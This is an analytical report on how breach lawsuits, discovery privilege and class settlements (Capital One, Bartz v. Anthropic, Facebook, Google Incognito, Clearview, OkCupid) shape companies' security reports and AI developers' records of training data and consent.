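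Levine (2026), in *OneMain Financial Data Breach Class Action Lawsuits*, counts at least nine proposed class actions over a breach at a consumer lender that exposed names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The breach happened in May 2026, customers received notices in September, and lawyers had filed all nine lawsuits by 5 October. Muncaster (2026), in *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*, reports several class actions against IDScan over stolen driver's licence data.

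In the model of the developer's choice, q is the chance that someone brings a collective case. Filing counts overstate q for breaches, because most breaches never lead to a suit. The counts do suggest that a suit follows quickly once a large breach becomes public. The company can't keep the breach quiet, because the law requires it to notify people. Developers rarely have to tell anyone that they have copied a recording, so their chance of being sued depends more on what outsiders discover.

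### Do companies improve their security?

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, studied 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. In such an attack, criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. The researchers paired each organisation with one of similar size in the same industry that had not reported an attack, then used a commercial database to compare which security products the two groups had installed in 2018 and 2022. The five functions in the table come from a US government framework, which recommends that every organisation be able to identify risks, protect its systems, detect attacks, respond and recover.

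| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| All product categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Security products installed | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

The groups were almost identical before the attacks, and both bought more security products over the next four years. The researchers subtracted the second group's growth from the first's, a method called difference-in-differences. Attacked organisations gained an extra 0.47 functions, or roughly one for every two organisations. They also gained an extra 0.64 core categories, 0.86 categories overall and about 1.5 products, though the difference in products was not statistically significant.

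This is fairly good evidence that organisations respond to an attack. It doesn't show how much of the response is due to lawsuits, because the comparison does not separate sued organisations from the rest. Ransomware is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of lawsuits, since many attacks stop a business from working without exposing anyone's data. And an installed product is only a sign of better security, since a company may buy software that nobody configures properly.

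Hajizada and colleagues also review earlier work on what companies do after a breach. Bana and colleagues (2025) found that companies hire more IT and security staff. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that companies spend more on IT but start fewer new IT projects. Shaikh and Siponen (2024) found that companies invest more in security when a breach has cost them more. This last finding comes closest to being about lawsuits, because the cost of a breach includes legal bills, but it also includes investigators, notices and repairs.

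States adopted disclosure laws at different times, so researchers have also compared companies or residents in states that already had a law with those in states that did not. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used such a comparison to estimate that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Mihet et al. (2024) used one to study companies' finances and innovation. Similar studies have found that companies hold more cash once disclosure is mandatory. That suggests they expect breaches to cost more, but a company can save money for a lawsuit without changing its security.

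*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether customers punish a company that loses their data, as supporters of these laws have mostly assumed. It studies Home Depot, an American home improvement chain from which hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014, using one bank's records of debit card sales at 302 stores over 20 weeks. The paper compares 188 stores whose customers could easily switch to a Lowe's, the main rival, within three miles with 114 stores whose customers could not. After the news broke in September, the researchers could detect no difference between the two groups' sales.

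Given the margins of error, the result does not rule out a relative fall of up to about 16% in sales or about 5% in store visits. The comparison would also miss any fall that affected both groups of stores equally. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Janakiraman and colleagues in which customers did spend less in the part of a retailer's business that had suffered a breach, although the effect faded.

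If customers rarely leave after a breach, more of the pressure on companies has to come from lawsuits and regulators. Home Depot seemed to agree. In its public statement that September, it listed liabilities, litigation and repairs among the financial risks but did not mention lost sales.

None of these researchers isolates the effect of a lawsuit. A bad breach causes both the suit and the new spending, so a simple comparison of companies that were and weren't sued would overstate the effect of lawsuits. A better test would use differences unrelated to the breach, for example by comparing similar breaches in regions where appeal courts do and don't accept fear of identity theft as an injury. The best evidence of how lawsuits affect records comes from interviews with the people who write them or tell others not to write them.

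### Why a company can withhold some documents

American companies can withhold certain documents from discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs. Work-product immunity covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect litigation. An opponent can sometimes overcome this immunity by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no other practical way to get an equivalent. The underlying facts stay open to discovery, as do the logs that a company's servers produce.

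After a breach, a company usually hires investigators to find out how the attackers got in, both to fix its systems and to help its lawyers defend it. Whether the investigators' report is privileged depends largely on which purpose a judge thinks mattered more. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how badly lawyers can misjudge whether a report will be privileged.

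Their main example is Capital One, a bank from which a hacker took the data of about 100 million customers in 2019. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the firm then hired Mandiant, a security company, under an agreement that it would work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report explained where the bank's defences had failed and what the bank should do next. Mandiant sent it first to Debevoise, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

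After customers sued Capital One over its 2019 data breach, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank in 2020 to give them Mandiant's report on the breach. The judge held that business needs were the "driving force" behind the report, since the bank had not shown that the report would have looked different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank's existing contract with Mandiant and the sharing of the report with many people outside the legal department also counted against it.

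Other courts have drawn the line in various places:

- In 2021 a federal court in Pennsylvania also refused to protect a breach report, in a case against Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores.
- Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a breach in 2015, tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The judge called them "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and said that putting lawyers in charge of them made no difference.
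- Target, a retailer, ran two investigations after its 2013 breach. It accepted that the one for the payment card companies was open to discovery, and the court protected the other, which its lawyers had supervised.
- Arby's, a restaurant chain, kept an assessment from before its breach confidential because it had hired the consultant solely to help a lawyer judge whether it complied with card security rules.

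### What lawyers tell investigators not to write

Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. They spoke to lawyers at 70% of the firms, and investigators at 65% of the security companies, that have arrangements with more than two major cyber insurers. They took notes instead of recording because early participants were uneasy about being recorded, and later sent all participants a summary to correct.

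None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the investigators would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer said about three-quarters of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, but at most a quarter did afterwards.

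When lawyers allow a report, they usually help write it. One lawyer tells investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days over whether a report could call a particular server vulnerable.

Lawyers are especially wary of recommendations in data breach reports. One gave the example of a report that recommends nine improvements, of which the client makes only three. If another attack succeeds because the client didn't make one of the other six, the report becomes evidence of negligence. Lawyers also worry that general security advice makes an investigation look like ordinary business, which weakens the claim to privilege.

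Lawyers restrict who receives the findings for the same reason. Under the strictest rules, investigators must copy a lawyer into every email and may not discuss conclusions by phone without one. Some lawyers summarise the findings in their own memo, which is more likely to be privileged, but investigators complained that these summaries contain mistakes. Lawyers also routinely refuse to give insurers and regulators written findings, and brief them by phone instead. One regulator had nearly stopped asking for reports because there was usually none.

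According to the investigators, this makes companies less secure. A technical team can't check a year later whether it has followed advice that nobody wrote down, and it can't show the advice to managers when it asks for money. Some advice can't be given orally at all. One investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 network addresses to block. The reports that do exist are also misleading as a group, because lawyers are more willing to commission one when the company had good defences.

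Many of the lawyers disagreed and considered an oral briefing sufficient. Some described written recommendations as boilerplate that security companies use to sell more services. A few shared the investigators' concerns, and one said that having no recommendations would look like an obvious attempt to hide information from plaintiffs.

The interviews are strong evidence that the practice exists, since the lawyers were describing conduct that does not flatter them. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because the participants were not a random sample and did not include companies' own general counsel. The study also did not measure whether companies without reports suffer more breaches. Investigators sell reports, so they have an interest in saying that companies need them.

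The reaction is surprisingly large, given that most breaches never lead to a suit and few suits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that the market for lawyers explains part of it. Cyber insurers send many clients to a few specialist firms, which handle large numbers of breaches at low hourly rates. These firms benefit from emphasising privilege, because it is a large part of the reason to put a lawyer in charge of mostly technical work. An AI developer with its own legal department might be less cautious, or cautious for different reasons.

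### Would an audit of a training set go the same way?

Suppose the developer that collected podcasts from 9,400 feeds asks an engineer to review the collection. She reports that 8,800 feeds came without a signed release and that 1,150 forbid automated copying, and she recommends removing all of them and retraining both models. The developer removes only the 1,150 and does not retrain the models. If a podcast host later sued, the review would be as useful to the host's lawyer as the report with nine recommendations, so a cautious lawyer for the developer would have asked the engineer for an oral briefing instead of a written report.

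Most records of training data, however, are more like the records that companies keep before a breach. Almost everyone Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said that the fear of discovery has little effect on security tests and assessments before an attack, even though courts rarely protect these documents from discovery. Lawyers sometimes tone down the language, remove red "high-risk" labels or leave an unfavorable assessment in draft, but companies still commission the work because they think it prevents attacks.

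The table compares documents about training data with the most similar security documents. The last two columns are inferences from the rulings and interviews above, and courts have not tested most of them for training data.

| Document about training data | Closest security equivalent | Do engineers need it? | Is it likely to be privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of addresses, dates and hashes | Server logs and inventories | Yes | No |
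| Filtering scripts and training settings | Records of how systems are configured | Yes | No |
| Releases and copies of each feed's terms | Contracts with customers | Rarely | No |
| Regular review of the dataset's quality | Premera's yearly audits | Yes | Rarely |
| Lawyers' review of missing consent, after a complaint | Capital One's breach report | No | Perhaps, if only the lawyers use it |

The analogy with breach reports is weak for the first two rows, because engineers need to know which files went into a model to repeat a training run, remove duplicates or trace a fault to a bad batch of data. A lawyer can replace a written breach report with a phone call, but a record of 212,000 episodes has to be written down. A developer that stopped logging its data to avoid lawsuits would make its own models harder to improve.

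If the fear of discovery affects AI developers as it affects companies after a breach, they would keep detailed records of their data sources but almost none of consent. A speech model learns equally well from a recording whether or not the speaker agreed, so engineers have no technical reason to record consent. Records like these would help plaintiffs more than the developer, so a lawyer might press for vaguer source logs too, with entries such as "public podcasts" instead of each address. The engineers would then have to decide how much detail they could give up.

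The reassuring finding about security tests may also apply poorly to a review of consent. One lawyer explained that the benefits of a security assessment outweigh its legal risk because it is very unlikely to identify the exact weakness that a later attacker uses. A consent review that finds 8,800 feeds without releases would document the conduct that the hosts would sue over, whether or not anyone hacks the developer.

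Before a breach, a company can't normally claim work-product immunity, because it has no particular lawsuit to expect. A large AI developer already faces several lawsuits, so its lawyers could more plausibly say that they ordered a review because of litigation. A privileged review could do some good if it led the developer to remove recordings. But the lawyers would want to keep it from most people, including the engineers who would have to make the changes.

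A privileged review can't make the dataset auditable. A company that shows the review to an outside auditor may lose the privilege, and courts disagree about whether showing it to regulators has the same effect. The company normally can't quote the favourable parts in court and withhold the rest. The privilege also covers only the review, so plaintiffs who reach discovery can still ask to examine the dataset.

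### Protecting the report and publishing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping a company's efforts to learn from a breach separate from the evidence that others use to hold it responsible. They would create a new privilege for everything a company writes in response to a breach, including messages among its own technical staff. The privilege would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company would keep it after sharing a report with insurers, regulators or auditors. They also suggest barring plaintiffs from using improvements made after a breach as evidence that the earlier security was inadequate, similar to the rule US courts already have for repairs after an accident.

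In exchange, companies would have to disclose more. One option is to extend a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government. A more ambitious option is to preserve server logs, copies of disks and other evidence through a separate process and give them to plaintiffs in discovery. This proposal is modeled on the payment card industry, which requires a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data. Under the proposal, automated tools could turn raw logs, which are hard to interpret, into reports.

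They deliberately leave out documents from before the breach. They object that earlier proposals for a "cybersecurity privilege", which included these documents, could let companies hide routine scans and logs from the people those companies had harmed, even though there is little evidence that the fear of discovery discourages such work.

The same reasoning would protect a developer's frank review of where consent is missing for its training data, but not its log of the data's sources. Unlike the environmental audit privilege that Arlen and Kraakman criticised, this protection would require the developer to give outsiders the facts in return. Software could write the log as the data is copied, before the developer's lawyers could edit it.

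Lawmakers would have difficulty deciding when the duty to disclose should begin. A breach is a single event that a company eventually discovers, whereas a developer may copy and reuse data continuously for years. The duty could begin at the start of each large training run, but somebody would have to define "large" and check that the developer had not left files out. The privilege would also benefit developers more than breached companies, since a review of consent often comes close to admitting liability. Lawmakers would be giving up better evidence in return for the log, so they would need to be fairly sure that the log was complete.

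### A breach at a company that supplies training data

Lawsuits over data breaches have now reached the training data industry. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up valued at $10 billion, hires contractors to give feedback that other companies use to train AI models. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 attackers got into its systems, reportedly through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, cites reports that the attackers took several terabytes of data, potentially including sensitive personal and professional information about contractors and job candidates.

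Plaintiffs filed the first suits in the federal court for northern California on 1 April. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes one that seeks damages for a nationwide class and alleges that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. By 22 April there were at least seven class actions, according to Bindley (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal*, and workers were suing over the collection of their data as well as its exposure. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists claims including negligence, invasion of privacy, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment. These are allegations, and the speed of the filings is little indication of their strength.

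The plaintiffs in the first cases were contractors who had trained AI models through Mercor's platform, HR Dive reports. Because Mercor had recruited them, a court could define the group from the company's files, which would not be possible for podcast guests whose voices a crawler had copied.

Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. That commercial decision took weeks, while a class action can take years. A developer that can stop buying from a supplier can also insist on better security or better consent records before it buys again, though it probably has a stronger interest in security.

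The breach also shows a risk of keeping good records that the model of the developer's choice left out. To prove that 40,000 people agreed to the use of their work, a company has to keep their names and signatures, usually for years. Hackers can steal that file, and the people in it can then sue over the theft even if they all gave valid consent. If each had a claim of $100, the company would risk losing $4 million. It could reduce the risk by using only codes for contributors in the training log and storing their names in a separate, better-protected system. An auditor could then check most of the log without seeing names, and would need the second system only to contact a sample of contributors.

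## What class settlements have required companies to do

A judge who finds that a company misused people's data usually orders it to pay damages. In a settlement, however, the two sides can agree to almost anything a judge will approve, including data deletion, new consent rules and inspections by outsiders. If lawsuits directly improve developers' records of training data, the evidence is most likely to appear in settlement terms.

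The tables compare six agreements. Four are class settlements, with Anthropic, Facebook, Google and Clearview AI. The other two come from a case that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups brought against Clearview, and one that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought against the dating service OkCupid.

| Agreement | Money | Payment per person | Lawyers' fees | Claims released |
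|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (copyright, approved 2026) | $1.5bn | About $3,000 a book, shared among its owners | $101.6m (6.8%) | Copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025 |
| Facebook face recognition (approved 2021) | $650m | At least $345 for each claimant | $97.5m (15%) | Illinois users' claims over face recognition |
| Google Incognito (agreed 2024) | None | None | No fund to take them from | Claims for a court order, but not for damages |
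| Clearview class action (approved 2025, vacated 2026) | 23% of the company, worth about $52m | Ten, five or one shares, depending on the state | 39.1% | All claims that were or could have been part of the case |
| ACLU v. Clearview (2022) | None | None | No fund to take them from | The groups' own claims |
| FTC v. OkCupid and Match (proposed 2026) | None | None | Each side pays its own | The FTC's claims |

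| Agreement | Deletion of data | Deletion of models | Future consent | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Files from two pirate libraries, and copies of them | None | None | Accounting of the payments |
| Facebook | Illinois users' face templates, unless they agree to keep them | None | Face recognition off unless the user turns it on | None reported |
| Google Incognito | Billions of browsing records, some of them de-identified instead | None | Clearer notices; third-party cookies blocked by default for five years | None reported |
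| Clearview class action | None | None | None | A settlement master may inspect the company's accounts |
| ACLU v. Clearview | Illinois residents can opt out of search results | None | Private customers only where the Illinois biometric law allows | None reported |
| FTC v. OkCupid and Match | None | None | Privacy statements must be true | The FTC can demand documents and interview staff |

None of the six settlements requires a company to delete a trained model, log the sources of its training data or let an outside auditor check such a log.

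### Why pirated copies cost Anthropic $1.5 billion

*Bartz v. Anthropic* did not concern personal data, but it shows how much a company may have to pay because of where it got its data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in 2024.

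In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on the books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He ruled that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and he sent that claim to trial.

Anthropic's liability depended on how it had obtained the books, although a model presumably learns the same things from a scanned copy as from a pirated one. If a second-hand copy costs $20, the company could have bought every book in the settlement for less than $10 million, under 1% of what it agreed to pay. Silicon Canals notes that the settlement leaves the fair use ruling intact, although the ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases.

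Whether copyright owners were paid depended on how well the pirated collections were catalogued. Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, the two pirate libraries, came with catalogues that let the lawyers match files to book numbers and copyright registrations. Judge Alsup certified a class for those libraries but not for Books3, a third pirated collection, at least partly because its files lacked the details needed to identify the books reliably.

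The settlement class covers 482,460 works. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator sent notices that were not returned to the owners of 99.5% of the works, and owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by mid-April. That claim rate is unusually high for a class action. It depended on publishers' files and on book numbers, and a podcast guest whose voice is in a training set has no similar identifier.

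The settlement was also far below the roughly $72 billion that a jury could have awarded for wilful infringement, at the legal maximum of $150,000 a work. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

### Files destroyed, models untouched

Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies that came from them. It doesn't have to change any of its models. In the agreement, it states that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially.

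If the statement is right, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over files that were never used to train its products, and deleting those products would not have removed anything learned from the files. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic trained but did not release. The writers' lawyers had extensive discovery before they settled, so they could probably check the statement. Readers of the agreement can't check it because the training records remain private.

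One author objected that Anthropic should have to delete its models. Others asked for a licensing scheme or for Claude to credit its sources. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, held that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She is withholding a tenth of the lawyers' fee until the two sides file an accounting, which they must do after the payments go out. But her approval order does not name anyone to confirm that the pirated files have been deleted.

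The destruction is also subject to Anthropic's duties to preserve evidence. Owners of 1,802 works opted out and can still sue, so the company may have to keep some of the files for a while.

The release of claims may affect Anthropic's future conduct more than the deletion does. Authors gave up claims over past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over anything Claude writes and over any copying on or after 25 August 2025. The Authors Guild points out that a judge rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims. Anthropic's settlement does not release them, so another download from a pirate library would expose the company to another lawsuit.

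Some authors want more from the Anthropic settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against its approval. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, and that the judge struck them because non-members have no right to object.

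### Facebook's face templates

Facebook used to scan the faces in photographs and suggest whom to tag. For each user, it stored a face template, a set of numbers that describes their face. Illinois users sued in 2015 under BIPA, the state's biometric law, and in February 2021 Judge James Donato approved a $650 million settlement. Nearly 1.6 million of the about 6.9 million eligible people filed claims, so each was due at least $345. If everyone had filed, each would have been due about $80.

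Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off for users who had not opted in and to delete class members' templates unless they gave express consent after a separate notice. Of the four class settlements, this one comes closest to requiring valid consent and deletion on request. It was fairly easy to carry out because Facebook filed each template under an account, so it could delete one person's template without touching the others. A developer can't delete one person's data from a trained model's weights in this way.

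In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, went much further than the settlement required and announced that it would shut down the tagging system and delete the templates of more than a billion people worldwide. It kept DeepFace, the software that had produced them. Meta cited public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules. The lawsuit probably contributed, since the announcement came eight months after the settlement was approved, but the FTC had also imposed conditions on Facebook's face recognition in 2019. In 2024 Meta began using face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that show celebrities.

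The $650 million settlement was modest for Facebook, equal to about eight days of its 2020 profit of about $29 billion.

### Deletion without payment

Users of Google's Chrome browser sued in 2020, alleging that Google kept collecting their browsing data after they switched to Incognito, its private mode. They sought $5 billion. The class got no money in the settlement, but Google agreed to delete billions of records and explain more clearly what Incognito does, according to Fortune (2024).

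The settlement gave users no money, mostly because of an earlier ruling. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had let the users sue as a class for a court order but not for damages, so their lawyers had no class-wide damages to negotiate over. The settlement therefore did not resolve damages claims, and Michigan Public (2024) reports that individuals can still bring them in California's state courts. Winston & Strawn's *Google Agrees to Scrub Users' "Incognito" Browsing Data* (2024) records that the plaintiffs' lawyers had already filed claims there for more than a thousand people.

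The two sides disagreed about what the deletion was worth. The plaintiffs' lawyers valued the settlement at between $4.75 billion and $7.8 billion, mostly by estimating the advertising that Google could have sold with the data. Google said it was only deleting old technical data that it had never linked to anyone. If Google is right, the deletion cost it little and did little for users. Outsiders could not easily check who was right, because the evidence was the records themselves.

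The agreement covers data from June 2016 to the end of 2023. CPO Magazine notes that Google could strip identifying details from some records instead of deleting them. For five years, Incognito must also block by default third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Google had already introduced that setting in 2020, so the requirement didn't change how the browser worked, but it prevents Google from dropping the setting during those years.

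### A stake in Clearview

Clearview AI copies photographs of people from public websites and converts each face into numbers used to search for matches. A customer who uploads a stranger's photograph gets back other pictures of that person and links to the pages they came from. After *The New York Times* described the company in January 2020, people in several states filed class actions, and a panel of judges combined the cases in Chicago.

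The mediator, a retired judge, attested that Clearview couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so the class's lawyers accepted a stake in the company. If Clearview went public or changed hands, the class would receive the equivalent of 23% of it. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the approval, by the end of September 2027. At the $225 million valuation that the class put forward, the stake was worth $51.75 million. Biometric Update put the lawyers' fees at 39.1%, and an estimate it reported earlier left about $31 million for everyone else.

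The agreement placed no new limit on what Clearview does. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed it, as Biometric Update's *AGs from 22 states and DC oppose Clearview's biometric data privacy settlement* reports. According to the National Law Review, a central objection was that the agreement did not require Clearview to stop collecting biometric data. The people in the database would also profit if Clearview grew, which it does by searching their faces on behalf of more customers. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls the arrangement a "future stakes settlement" and presents it as a response to defendants that have little cash or use bankruptcy to limit what they owe.

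In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval, but not because of the missing conduct terms. Judge David Hamilton, writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), found no inherent problem with leaving them out:

- The Illinois law could support an order only for Illinois residents, and the ACLU's settlement already gave them one.
- The nationwide claim was for unjust enrichment, for which courts ordinarily award money, and the rules differ from state to state.
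- Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model without a trial, and a trial might have used up its assets before it paid anyone.

The problem was how the lawyers divided the money. An Illinois resident would get ten shares, a resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and anyone else one. Every class representative who approved the split lived in one of those four states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get one share. The judges sent the case back to the trial court. The two sides could still agree a different deal, and a similar one with separate representatives for the people who get less could be approved without any terms on the company's conduct.

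### What the ACLU got from the same company

The ACLU and several other groups had sued Clearview in an Illinois state court and settled in May 2022 without taking damages. A permanent injunction bars Clearview from opening its database to private parties except as the Illinois law allows. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results by uploading a photograph, which the company uses to recognise them.

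The groups' lawyers had no fund to take a share of, and they obtained an injunction that the class lawyers did not. That fits the idea that lawyers' pay shapes the terms they seek, but it is only one comparison. Clearview had announced in 2020 that it would stop serving private companies, so the injunction restricted it less than it might seem. The ACLU also settled first. Hamilton reasoned that this had weakened the class's best claims for an injunction, and the class lawyers may have asked for less because the ACLU had already won one.

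Under both settlements, Clearview could keep collecting photographs from the web and selling searches to the police and other government agencies. It has since extended its opt-out to people in states such as California and Virginia, after those states passed privacy laws. These laws changed Clearview's treatment of people outside Illinois more than either settlement did.

### OkCupid's photographs and Clarifai's models

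In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, a start-up that builds image recognition software, asked one of OkCupid's founders for data. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, he wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photographs, along with the users' locations and demographic details. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The companies had no contract, OkCupid set no limit on what Clarifai could do with the pictures, and OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer.

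Nobody told OkCupid's users that Clarifai had their photographs. They learned of it in 2019 from *The New York Times*, and OkCupid then denied having helped Clarifai, according to the complaint. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information. One of the founders had sent the photographs from his personal email account, so those emails were about the closest thing the dataset had to a provenance record.

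Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user in Illinois, filed a class action against Clarifai in 2020 under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. In March 2021 Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case because Clarifai had too little connection to Illinois. She did not decide whether Clarifai had broken the law. Her *Opinion and Order* lists 58 sales of Clarifai's demographic model to two Illinois customers, worth about seven cents in all. Stein sued again in Delaware in March 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022).

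The FTC proposed a settlement in March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal data. They pay nothing, and the order doesn't require anyone to delete photographs or models. It needed a federal judge's signature to take effect.

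The order includes duties that the class settlements lack. For ten years the companies must create records of privacy complaints and any other records needed to prove that they are complying, and they must keep each record for five years. On written request, they must produce documents and let the FTC question employees. A company can't easily prove that its statements about sharing data are true without knowing where its data went, so these duties might push OkCupid towards keeping proper records of transfers. However, they don't bind the company that trained on the photographs OkCupid supplied.

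Clarifai then reported deletions that nobody had ordered. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted every model trained on them and had not passed the data to anyone else. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. No outsider has reported checking the deletion, and Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models. Face recognition models dating back to 2014 are probably worth little now, so deleting them may have been an inexpensive way to end the matter.

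### Why lawyers may choose money over audits

In the Ninth Circuit, the class lawyers' share of the fund usually starts at 25%. If a developer willing to spend $50 million to end a case pays it all in cash, a 25% fee comes to $12.5 million. If $10 million of that goes to outside audits of its training data instead, the fund shrinks to $40 million and the fee to $10 million. The Ninth Circuit lets judges add the value of a conduct term to the fund only when they can measure it accurately, and the Google case shows how hard that is. A judge may raise the percentage to reward good conduct terms, but a lawyer can't count on it.

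The class's lawyer may also have good reasons to prefer cash to audits. Many of the class members she represents would rather have the money. An audit mostly protects people whose data the developer has not collected yet, and they aren't her clients. Audits also last for years, so she would have to monitor them long after she had received most of her fee.

An auditor's findings could help the next plaintiff, so a developer may agree to an audit only if the settlement payment is much smaller. Even a plaintiffs' lawyer who wanted an audit might then decide that it would cost her clients too much.

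None of the eight original class representatives in the Clearview case accepted the settlement. In asking the judge to approve it, the lead lawyers strongly implied that the representatives' own lawyers disagreed with them about strategy. Some of those lawyers had proposed taking only an injunction and using the available cash for legal fees, and others wanted to litigate until Clearview went bankrupt. The lead lawyers found four new representatives who agreed to the settlement, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag". It is hard to tell which plan would have served the class best, since the injunction proposal was hardly more selfless than settling for a stake in the company.

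Judges can weaken the link between the settlement fund and the lawyers' fee by basing the fee on hours worked. In *Bartz*, the lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín started with 34,382 hours of actual and expected work, worth about $27.1 million at the lawyers' own rates, and multiplied that amount by 3.75 to get $101.6 million. Under this method, moving some of the fund into an audit need not cut the fee. But lawyers can't rely on it while they negotiate, because a judge usually chooses the method after the deal is signed.

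### Do judges and prices make audits unnecessary?

Defenders of class settlements reply that judges review every one, and in these cases the review did change the outcomes. Donato refused to approve Facebook's initial $550 million deal in 2020, and Facebook added $100 million. In *Bartz*, Alsup rewrote parts of the class definition and the notice, and Martínez-Olguín later cut the requested fee by almost half. The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of the Clearview settlement.

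All of these corrections concerned the amount of money, who received it or what people were told. A judge decides whether a settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate for the class, and can't add a term that neither side proposed. Hamilton wrote that weighing the benefits and dangers of face recognition is a job for legislatures. Judges also have reason to distrust terms that require a company to change its conduct, because lawyers have used worthless ones to justify large fees. In a 2014 case over glucosamine pills, the Seventh Circuit found that changes to the wording on the bottles gave buyers nothing of value. An audit by a firm that the developer chose and paid could be worthless too.

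Another reply is that having to pay is enough. A developer that must pay for the harm it does will look for the cheapest way to avoid doing it, and it knows its own systems far better than a judge does. *Bartz* is good evidence for this view. Developers now know that a pirated book can cost them about $3,000, while buying a copy to scan costs a tiny fraction of that. A sensible company would check where its books came from without being ordered to.

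The argument that settlements deter companies is weaker for personal data. Facebook's settlement came to about $94 for each eligible user before fees, less than a tenth of the $1,000 that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act sets for a negligent violation. A settlement also can't deter a company that, like Clearview, has no money to pay it.

The *Bartz* settlement paid for books in catalogued collections, while the owners of books in the poorly labelled Books3 could not sue as a class. A developer could respond by buying its books, or by making sure that nobody can identify what it copied. Hiding the source is harder with books, because their text often includes the title and author, than with unlabelled voice recordings. Large payments might therefore lead developers to get books from more legitimate sources but keep less detailed records of voice data.

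### Which cases reach a settlement

The settlements in the tables are not typical of lawsuits over data. Companies rarely offer much until the plaintiffs have survived the early motions, and many plaintiffs don't get that far. The Gemini users lost their case for lack of evidence of harm, and the man who sued LinkedIn withdrew after nine days. In *Bartz* and the Facebook case, judges had certified classes before the companies made their offers. Facebook also knew its users by name. Settlements therefore come disproportionately from cases with good evidence of whose data the company held, and anyone who studied only those cases would think that people can usually find out whether a company has their data.

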